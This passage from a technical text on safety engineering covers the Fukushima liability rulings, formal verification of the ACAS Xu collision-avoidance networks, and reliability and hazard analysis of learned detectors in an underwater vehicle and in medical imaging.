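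| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Four executives | Yes | Yes | Executives owe TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Two executives, on criminal charges | No | Not decisive | Acquitted |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | The executives, in the shareholders' suit | No | Not decisive | Executives owe nothing |

### Would a seawall have kept the water out?

Evacuees who sued the government relied on the industry minister's power to order an operator to bring its plant up to the technical standards. High courts had sided with them in three of the four cases that reached the Supreme Court, according to *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC. The exception was the Tokyo High Court's ruling of January 2021. Jiji Press reported in *福島第1原発事故、国の責任否定 津波予見できず* (2021) that the judges held that the Long-Term Assessment did not fit with the civil engineers' findings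 from the same year as the assessment, and that neither a seawall nor watertight buildings would have prevented the accident.

The Supreme Court decided all four cases for the state on 17 June 2022, by three votes to one, without ruling on whether the flood was foreseeable. The majority reasoned that if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the Long-Term Assessment, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to stop the wave in its own estimate, because Japanese plants at the time relied on keeping the whole site dry. That wall would have been strongest in the south-east, and the actual tsunami would have come over or around it and flooded the generators. Since the order would probably not have prevented the accident, the state was not liable for failing to give it.

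The Sendai judges had faced the same uncertainty but reached the opposite result. They held that once the evacuees had named reasonably specific precautions, the state had to show that these would have failed, and that it had not done so. No one can test what would have happened with a wall in place, so the result depends a good deal on which side has to prove it.

Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the minister could have recognised the danger by about July 2003. Because a wall takes years to build, and the reactors were running with every generator exposed to the same flood, he thought TEPCO should have made the buildings and generator rooms watertight in the meantime. This would have been much quicker, and some plants in Japan and abroad had already done it to some extent. He also thought TEPCO should have kept this protection after finishing the wall, because an estimate that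 had just risen fivefold could easily rise again.

Justice Hiroyuki Kanno gave the best reply to Miura in his concurring opinion. He wrote that no expert seemed to have argued seriously before the accident that a plant needed watertight buildings in addition to a seawall, so demanding them meant applying lessons learned from the accident. Miura answered that experts could hardly have discussed the problem when TEPCO had not published the estimate. This seems right, but it does not prove that watertight doors would have worked. Doors designed for 2.6 metres of water would have faced up to 5.5 metres, and to argue that they would have held, Miura had to rely on a generous safety margin and on the buildings having survived the wave without serious structural damage.

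Justice Koichi Kusano instead asked what would have happened if the smaller tsunami in TEPCO's estimate had hit an unprepared plant. He went through the plant reactor by reactor and concluded that it would probably have escaped a meltdown, because grid power would have survived the weaker shaking and most of the switchgear would have stayed dry. He therefore reasoned that an order would have been unnecessary for the estimated tsunami and useless against the actual one. His argument leaves out tsunamis between those two sizes, which a wall with an ordinary margin might have stopped. It also depends on luck, as he admitted with some horror. Reactor 3, for instance, happened to be drawing its grid power through reactor 2 that day because of building work.

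Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the flood had been foreseeable, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice (2024). *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* records that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more evacuee suits in January 2026. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court also ruled that the state was not liable, finding that regulation would hardly have averted the accident, but it ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs, according to 张 (2026) in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. TEPCO also lost in the Sendai High Court on 16 October 2026, in a suit by residents of the evacuated Tsushima district, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

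Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for nuclear damage whether or not it was at fault, so these awards to evacuees do not show that TEPCO should have foreseen the flood.

### How sure the executives had to be

The criminal case began in February 2016, when court-appointed lawyers acting as prosecutors indicted Muto, his superior Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata for professional negligence. The charges concerned the deaths of 44 people, mostly sick and elderly patients who had to evacuate, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. The district court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024. The Supreme Court rejected the final appeal on 5 March 2025, and the acquittals of the other two became final six days later (The Japan Times, 2025).

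The charge, as the Tokyo High Court (2023) summarised it, was that the three defendants could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level and had kept the plant running without protecting it. To acquit them on foreseeability, the judges had to find even a wave just above that level unforeseeable. News agencies described the finding more narrowly, saying in wording carried by Newsday that "a tsunami of the size that hit the plant" was unforeseeable. The defendants had a document that put the height of a possible tsunami at 15.7 metres, so the judges must have meant that the document did not make such a wave likely enough, or certain enough, for a criminal conviction, rather than that nobody had thought of it.

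Forty-eight shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf, arguing that its executives were responsible for its losses from the disaster. On 13 July 2022, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered four executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, then about $97 billion. The judges found that the Long-Term Assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and took a similar view of the 2008 estimate. They regarded Muto's request for further study as a failure to act. They also held that the executives could have prevented the disaster, as Yamaguchi reported in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (2022).

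The Tokyo High Court reversed this on 6 June 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, presiding judge Toshikazu Kino said that TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for starting construction work quickly. The experts' predictions were not "pressing data", according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

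So a company can hold a warning, and even be at fault for not taking it seriously, without its executives having a legal duty to act on it. Whether Muto's decision was reasonable depends partly on what he could have done instead. Sending a disputed estimate out for review is good practice if the alternative is to close a power station or spend years on a seawall, but it is much harder to defend if watertight doors could be fitted while the review goes on. Courts that ask only whether the wave was foreseeable are likely to miss this. In the commentary *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, the criminal-law professor 前田 (2025) describes Japanese judges as weighing the duty to foresee and the duty to avoid together, case by case, and finds the acquittal consistent with that practice.

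A rough calculation suggests that a nuclear operator should need little certainty before acting on a warning. The Long-Term Assessment implied about one tsunami earthquake every 130 years along the entire stretch of trench. If the stretch has room for four such earthquakes side by side, the section off Fukushima would produce one about every 530 years. If an engineer gave the assessment an even chance of being right, and thought that one in five of these earthquakes would flood the plant badly enough to melt a core, the risk would be about one in 5,300 a year. Miura cited an international safety objective of no more than about one in 10,000 a year for severe core damage at existing reactors from all causes. The engineer's estimate for tsunamis alone is nearly double that. Kusano's analysis of the smaller wave would justify a lower figure than one in five, but even at one in ten, the risk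 from tsunamis would roughly equal the limit for all causes.

This does not show that the executives were criminals, because a 50 per cent chance that a scientific claim is true is far too low to convict anyone, even if it can be ample reason to install watertight doors. Although the plant contained no learned component and the courts broadly agreed on how it had failed, they reached different conclusions because they applied different legal tests and required different degrees of certainty from the same two documents.

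### Judging a flood after it has happened

All these judges knew the outcome, unlike the people they were judging. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They asked some participants, as if at a planning hearing, whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. Others heard parallel evidence as if at a trial after the flood. Most of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion. A third group received instructions meant to counteract the bias, but these made no significant difference.

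Hindsight bias has less room than usual in the Fukushima case because the written record shows what the company calculated in 2008. But it can still affect how much weight a judge gives that calculation. Several expert bodies had considered the coast, and the Earthquake Research Committee now looks far-sighted because it had identified a risk at Fukushima. But the rupture it had predicted was about 200 kilometres long, and the actual one was 450. The disaster is therefore weaker evidence that the committee's assessment was reliable than it seems, and a judge should try to evaluate the assessment as if the tsunami had not happened.

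The defendants have won most of the final rulings over Fukushima, so hindsight bias, if it influenced the judges at all, did not decide the outcome. Hindsight even helped the defendants in one respect, because the Supreme Court's majority needed to know how high the water had come and from which side to conclude that a seawall would have failed. Nobody at TEPCO or the regulator knew that in 2008. If the wave had been only a metre or two higher than the estimate, a wall might have held it back, and the state might have been liable for the same inaction. Relying on the actual wave makes sense in a compensation suit, where judges have to decide whether the failure to act caused the particular loss, but it makes the 2022 ruling poor evidence about whether the plant's risk assessment was good enough.

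## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs

Unlike the fuel depot and the nuclear plant, an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, relied on learned components. Its neural networks took five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and output one of five advisories. The networks were small enough for researchers to prove statements about every input they could receive, so input coverage can be determined more exactly than for almost any other learned component.

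### From a table to 45 networks

When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near a drone, ACAS Xu advises the drone to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second). Its fifth option is "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Engineers first calculated a score for each option in millions of possible encounters and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looked up the stored encounter nearest to the real one.

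The table originally took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still had 120 million grid points and needed over 2 gigabytes, which was too much for existing aircraft computers. Certifying new computers is slow and expensive, so the engineers wanted a version that needed less than about 120 megabytes. They trained a neural network to imitate the table, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones that together need less than 3 megabytes.

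An encounter has seven variables. Two of them determine which network the system uses: the previous advice (five values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values). The other five are the inputs to that network:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
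- the intruder's speed.

These networks have the whole table as their specification, whereas a pedestrian detector has only examples, so engineers can compare a network with its table at every grid point. Julian and colleagues found that where the table advised a turn, a network trained to preserve the table's preferences gave the same advice 90 to 94 per cent of the time. The disagreements were not necessarily faults, since in simulated encounters the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because it smoothed out jumps between grid points.

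### Proving something about every input

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the network's five 32-bit inputs can form about 10^48 combinations, and it could give bad advice on any untested combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to check all of them without running each one.

The method uses the simple structure of the networks. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Engineers call such a node a ReLU (rectified linear unit). Once the "on" and "off" nodes are known, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition.

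Suppose a network has one input, x, from −1 to 1, and two nodes. One node receives x and the other −x. Each node passes on what it receives if that is positive and zero otherwise, and the output is the sum of the two. Checking three cases is enough to show that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. If x is positive, only the first node is on, and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, only the second is on, and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. If x is zero, the output is zero.

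Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes, so there are up to 2^300 on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits. The Reluplex solver avoids going through most of them. It searches for a set of values that satisfies all the conditions at once, temporarily letting nodes break the on-off rule and then repairing them. It considers "on" and "off" as separate cases only for a node that it has had to repair five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each node could have, which can show that a node must be on because its total cannot be negative. Often, after the solver had split about a tenth of the nodes into cases, these ranges were enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

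### One property in words

The third of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns a head-on encounter. In the input region, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone within about 2.4 degrees of head-on. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960. The forbidden output is "clear of conflict".

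The solver searches for an input that breaks the property. A counterexample would be five numbers inside the region, which anyone could feed into the network to confirm that it gives the forbidden advice. A proof means that no such input exists, even among those that were never tested. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which they applied it, taking an average of about 11 minutes per network.

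The proof is complete for its region, but that region is only about one part in 40 million of the network's input space by volume. The region also covers a moment when advice can no longer help. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so if they are at the same height they will meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn would move the drone about 20 feet sideways, and aviation analysts define a near mid-air collision as passing within 500 feet. The property is a good check that the network has not learned something absurd, but an engineer can learn very little from it about whether the drone will avoid a collision.

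### The ten properties and their results

| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
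| 4. Intruder straight ahead and flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
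| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing. In the counterexample to property 8, the intruder was behind the drone and to its right, flying in roughly the same direction, and the two were 100 seconds from losing vertical separation. The network should have continued its weak left turn or reported no conflict, but for one input it gave other advice, which differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the researchers said that retraining would address it.

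Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues treat this as acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may advise a drone that is already turning to keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The solver correctly found that the networks broke the rule, and people then decided that the rule was too strict. If the solver had proved a badly chosen property, the proof would have been just as correct, but the bad choice would probably have been harder to notice.

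The solver can also check whether the network's advice changes abruptly between known cases, which engineers otherwise have to assume it does not. Katz and colleagues proved that changing the inputs by up to 0.025 could not alter the advice at any of five sample encounters, though a change of 0.05 could alter it at two of them.

### Network verification in 2025 and 2026

Newer solvers have since improved on these results. Researchers compare their solvers in an annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and included 186 questions about ACAS Xu, because the organisers now apply the first four properties to all 45 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks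 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The 186 include the questions that Reluplex could not answer.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million. The winning tool answered 94 per cent of the questions in the main track (3,164 of 3,373), though participants vote on which sets of questions that track includes.

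The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a solver can do, because the questions about image networks are much narrower. A typical one asks whether the network will still give a particular picture the same label if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. Even so, in a set of 60 such questions that Ladner and colleagues describe as challenging, the best tool answered 38. One network in that set, trained specially to make proofs easier, labelled 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, but a solver given up to 1,000 seconds per picture could prove that the label would survive changes of 2/255 for only 66 per cent. Each proof covers only small changes to one picture, and nobody can list all the pictures that a camera might take.

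### Rounding errors

A solver's proof applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round. Reluplex used rounded floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The researchers checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness". The aircraft's computer also rounds when it runs the network, and the results may differ on another processor or when the same sums are done in a different order. These differences hardly matter when the best advice wins by a wide margin, but when two scores are almost equal, the computer can choose one even though the solver has proved that the other always wins.

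The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so under the rules one tool could correctly prove a property that another correctly refuted. In 2026 they stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs and ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. They concede that borderline cases still depend on the details of that software. The tools also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late programming error. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

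### From correct advice to a safe flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, the drone moves, and the next advice depends on the drone's new position. A sequence of decisions can therefore satisfy all ten properties and still end in a collision. Engineers call a check on one decision open-loop, and a check on the whole cycle of advice and movement closed-loop.

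Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole loop was safe. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Then they worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, much as a fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether they would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until they ran out of possible earlier positions or reached the start of an encounter, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

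The search rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before running the networks, to keep the number of positions finite. It then replayed any collision it found on the original networks, without rounding. It usually took less than a minute to find a near mid-air collision in the original system.

In one case the drone was slow and the intruder fast. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was already too late. In another, the drone was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder crossed the line directly behind the drone. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle, which jumps from −180 to 180 degrees at that line although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran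 consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. A related system avoids the jump by taking positions as coordinates.

These encounters are rare, and random testing is a poor way to find them. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft were converging in height, and found about seven near-collisions. The drone was flying no faster than 343 feet a second in any of these, but the backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet a second.

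A proof of safety does exist for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, but only for the version of the system that rounds its inputs. The computer checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof gives the learned component a stated limit, as a pump has, but the limit is not very useful because 1,000 feet a second is about 680 miles an hour, faster than an airliner cruises.

Bak and Tran searched for collisions caused by the networks' advice, but the table might have led to some of the same ones, so their results don't show that the networks were worse. The slow drone might have needed a warning from further away than either could give. A collision-avoidance system can also prevent far more collisions than it causes, and simulations measure that balance. But an engineer who had read only the ten results from 2017 would have had no reason to expect the drone to turn back into the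 intruder's path.

Katz and colleagues had foreseen the general problem in 2017, when they left for later work the task of checking that the networks' advice actually prevents collisions. Writing more properties would have helped only if someone had thought of the right ones. Property 7, for instance, applies to every input that its network can receive. A proof of it would show that this network never advises a strong turn, but not whether a weak turn could cause a collision.

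Bak and Tran's backward search depends less on such guesses, because it starts from a collision and includes every sequence of advice that leads to one. It still leaves out an intruder that turns, a second intruder, a faulty sensor and a drone that responds late. Even when a computer can check every input, the analysis covers these hazards only if someone includes them.

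## An underwater vehicle with a learned object detector

The ACAS Xu networks took five numbers, so researchers could check every possible input. A camera image contains far too many numbers for that, so engineers who put a learned object detector into a safety-critical machine have to estimate how often it will fail and decide whether that is rare enough. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this for an underwater vehicle, with no accident to learn from. They carried out a HAZOP, built a fault tree, set a reliability target for the detector, and estimated its reliability to compare with that target.

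Their machine is a small underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and the power cables of wind farms. It follows a planned route, recognises the objects it has to inspect, keeps its distance from them and docks itself in a cage. The researchers ran it in a simulated copy of a laboratory wave tank containing six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. The detector was YOLOv3, a neural network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. They trained it on images from a larger simulated pool to keep it from memorising the tank.

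### From the HAZOP to a detector error

The team began with what a mission has to achieve, including recognising every asset, hitting nothing, keeping a minimum distance and docking safely. It then examined the flows of data between pieces of software, much as a HAZOP team in a chemical works would examine the pipes. For the flow from the detector to the path planner, the guide words included "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". Under "wrong value", the team listed misclassification as a cause, and erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection as consequences. The possible remedies included guiding the vehicle by sound, and staying as far away as possible whenever the detector is uncertain.

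None of this required knowledge of how the network works, which is a strength of the method. But "misclassification" is a single entry covering every image that might fool the detector. A team could also apply the guide words to the scene in front of the camera, which would suggest triggering conditions that engineers can test, such as less light, more silt, or only part of a barrel in view.

One deviation in a HAZOP table can have several causes and several consequences, so the table does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out chains of events first. One chain runs from a misclassified asset, through three intermediate events, to the loss of a safe distance to assets. It became one path in a fault tree, with that loss at the top and the detector's error at the bottom.

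Engineers can also work down such a tree, from the top event to the basic events. If they know the tolerable frequency of the top event, they can try values for the basic events until they find a combination that meets it at a reasonable cost. They then retrain the detector until it meets the value they chose for it.

This needs a tolerable frequency to start from, which the researchers did not have. They found nothing in safety standards that they could apply directly to systems with learned parts. They looked at principles from other industries, such as the French rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. They thought the best benchmark would be the human divers and remote operators who already inspect underwater equipment, but warned that records of how safely those people work may not exist. They therefore left the target as a symbol in a formula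 and could not establish whether the detector was good enough. They urged the industry to start collecting the data.

### The cell-weighted estimate

The quantity that they wanted to estimate is the probability that the detector misclassifies the next input it receives. This depends on the operational profile, which is a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into cells, estimate the error rate inside each cell, weight it by the cell's share of all inputs, and add up the results:

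overall error rate = sum over all cells of (share of inputs × error rate)

Suppose there are only three cells, for clear water, dim water and thick silt.

| Cell | Error rate | Share of inputs | Contribution | Share at a new site | Contribution at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.891 | 0.0009 |
| Dim | 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.0020 | 0.099 | 0.0020 |
| Silt | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |
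| Total | | 1 | 0.0034 | 1 | 0.0079 |

At the first site the overall error rate is 0.0034. The operator then moves the vehicle to a muddier site, where silt makes up a hundredth of the inputs instead of a thousandth. The error rate more than doubles, to 0.0079, although the model is unchanged. The share of errors caused by silt rises from about 15 per cent to about 64 per cent. If a fault tree allowed the detector an error rate of 0.005, the detector would meet that limit at the first site and exceed it at the second.

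A rate per input also has to be converted into a rate per mission. Successive video frames are too alike to count as separate trials, so Dong and colleagues define an input as the frame in which an object first comes into view. If a vehicle meets 20 objects on each mission, it will initially misclassify at least one of them on about one mission in 15 at a rate of 0.0034, and on about one in seven at a rate of 0.0079.

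The cells in the study were much smaller than "dim water". The researchers relied on the observation that, in image collections, pictures of different things always differ by at least some minimum amount. If a cell is small enough compared with that amount, every picture inside it should have the same correct label. One labelled picture then gives the right answer for the whole cell, so a computer can generate any number of variations within the cell and count how often the model gets them wrong.

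They first tried this on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is two numbers between 0 and 1. The smallest separation they found between points with different labels gave a limit of 0.004013, so they used 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004. Some cells contained points with conflicting labels, and the researchers cautiously gave these an error rate of 1. In each cell with no labelled points, they treated the model's most common answer as correct.

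Nobody could work through all the cells for the vehicle's images. Each image has 196,608 numbers, so the number of cells would have well over 100,000 digits. The researchers used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, and estimated from these how common that kind of image was. They then tested the detector on random variations of a sample of images and took a weighted average of the results.

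### Checking the estimate against ordinary tests

There is a simpler way to estimate the same quantity. If test inputs arrive in the same proportions as in real use, the share that the model gets wrong is already an estimate of its error rate in use. For the Siemens problem and two similar artificial ones, the two estimates differ a good deal:

| Data | Error rate on test data | Cell-weighted estimate | Ratio |
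|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 3.7 |
| Sparse artificial data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 9.7 |
| Dense artificial data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 1.5 |

Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom change the answer. The votes in empty cells may be a better explanation. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer wins the vote and the cell counts as free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, and the gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data. The researchers acknowledge that the vote fails wherever the model does worse than random guessing, and suggest paying people to label such regions if they can be found. Their estimate for the Siemens problem had an upper confidence limit of 0.0049, barely above the estimate, but that limit would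 not reflect this kind of error.

With photographs, the estimate was above or below the ordinary test result, depending on how the network had been trained. The researchers trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, in which the computer alters each training picture to fool the network.

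| Training | Error rate on test pictures | Cell-weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

An engineer would choose the first network based on the test pictures but the second based on the estimate. The difference comes from the variations within each cell, where each pixel could change by up to about a tenth of its range. The researchers assumed that all changes within a cell were equally likely. This may be a fair model of a noisy sensor, but it is probably a poor one for an underwater camera, because silt and failing light change neighbouring pixels together.

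Adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate for the vehicle too. But the detector's average precision on unaltered test images, which would be 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. For the docking cage it fell from 0.91 to 0.71, which matters because the vehicle has to dock by itself. The researchers also tried the method on a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and they concluded that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable when it reduces accuracy that much.

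The method rests on seven stated assumptions, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that several are hard to justify. One is that the collected data match the operational profile. This may well be false, because engineers often collect training data in balanced amounts, with as many barrels as pipes. Another, which they need for images, is that errors in the estimated profile are negligible compared with the uncertainty from testing only a sample of regions. In the three-cell example, though, changing only the profile more than doubled the answer.

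The sampled images also all come from the existing collection. If one input in 1,000 shows silt, a random collection of 1,000 images has a 37 per cent chance of including no silt. The estimate would then be 0.0029, and no one could tell from the calculation that anything was missing.

Ordinary random testing seems to achieve the same rigour as the cell method with weaker assumptions, although the researchers doubt that any other method can. It needs representative inputs and correct labels, but none of the assumptions about cells. The researchers object that the huge number of possible images would require a very large sample, but the sample size needed depends on how rare the failures are and hardly at all on the number of possible images. If a detector correctly labels 3,000 randomly chosen objects in a row, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate at that site is below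 about 0.001. The cell method is more useful when labels are expensive, or when the engineer already has good data and wants to know what happens if the mix of inputs changes.

### Accurate outputs that cause harm

The estimate counts misclassifications, but a detector can contribute to an accident without misclassifying anything. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, classify the ways a learned component can lead a system into danger according to whether its output is accurate and whether the developers expected that kind of output from their tests.

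| | Accurate output | Output in error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car measures its distance to old lane markings correctly, but roadworks have replaced them | Sensor errors make the lane edge look further away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone avoids an oncoming aircraft by turning left, but the rules of the air require both to turn right | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

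The accurate outputs are the useful addition, because ordinary failure analysis starts with a component failing. The drone's turn was the best action by the measure its developers had trained it on, and it would have avoided a collision if the other pilot had flown straight on. A fault tree whose only basic event for the drone's software is "wrong output" cannot represent that collision.

Suppose an underwater vehicle's detector correctly labels a pipe, and the planner keeps the distance prescribed for pipes, but a loose fishing net is hanging from the pipe. The vehicle gets caught in the net even though every label was right. An engineer could add "net" to the detector's categories, or change the planner to keep the vehicle clear of anything it cannot identify.

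Whether an output is accurate or erroneous depends on what the engineer compares it with. If a car measures its distance to old lane markings, the measurement can be accurate for those markings but wrong for the current lanes. Smith and colleagues define accuracy relative to the correct answer or, where there is none, the best value according to the training objective, so a badly chosen objective can make a dangerous output count as accurate. They offer the four modes as a guide to thinking about hazards and do not claim that the list is complete. They rely mainly on prevention through better training data and testing for expected outputs, and put more weight on monitors and back-up systems that work during operation for unexpected ones.

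### Looking beneath the basic event

A fault tree normally stops at the level where failure records exist. That is sensible for a pump, which the maintenance team can replace. But an engineer who wants to prevent another misclassification has to know what caused the last one, because a misclassification is not a component that the team can replace.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) divides the route to a failure into steps. A cause, such as a gap in the training data, leaves the model with an insufficiency, for example an inability to recognise people who are partly hidden. The insufficiency leads to an error only when a triggering condition occurs, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van. The error becomes a failure of the system only if later processing, such as a comparison with radar, does not correct it in time.

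Engineers can apply a different remedy at each step. They can collect more data on hidden pedestrians, retrain the model, keep the car off streets lined with vans, or add the radar check. Burton's table lists such measures for a pedestrian detector, each with a way to assess its effect. A comparison with other sensors can reveal a missed pedestrian, but he lists no measure that works during operation for an incorrect classification.

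Separating errors from failures also shows why an average error rate can be misleading. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame in a hundred, and the car is in danger only after three misses in a row. If the misses are scattered at random, the chance that any three consecutive frames are all misses is about one in a million. If the detector instead misses one pedestrian in a hundred in every frame, because of what that person is wearing, the chance is one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times higher for the same average error rate. Burton therefore wants evidence of how errors are distributed as well as how many there are. He also accepts that nobody can fully characterise the mix of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in use.

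In *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, Zeller proposes adding insufficiencies to the fault tree. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448.) In a component fault and deficiency tree, both ordinary failures and weaknesses of the algorithm lead to the system's hazards. For the underwater vehicle, "camera has lost power" and "detector cannot recognise a barrel covered in weed" would be separate entries, which is an improvement because a spare camera helps only with the first. The new entries still need probabilities, and the probability of the second depends on how many barrels have weed on them.

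Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. Analysts ask how each part of a system or step of a process could fail, then work out the consequences. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply it to the process of building a model, which they divide into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. One failure they list is that data arrive so late that the season has changed, so the model learns from conditions that no longer hold. They suggest specifying conditions such as season, place and time of day in each data request. Experienced developers already know about most of the failures in the table. It is useful because it gets a team to consider them before training, when data from a missing season are still easy to collect, and because safety engineers already use the format.

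### A doctor behind an AND gate

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied an FMEA and a fault tree to a hospital process in which software marks possible tumours on a scan and doctors decide on the treatment. They scored each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplied the three scores. A model that is not robust scored 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, twice the next highest score in the table, while a hardware failure scored 5.

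The model then looked much less alarming in the fault tree. A wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctors also fail to notice it, so an AND gate joins the two events. The researchers conclude that a hospital can safely use even an unreliable model if its doctors catch the errors, but they advise against depending on that alone.

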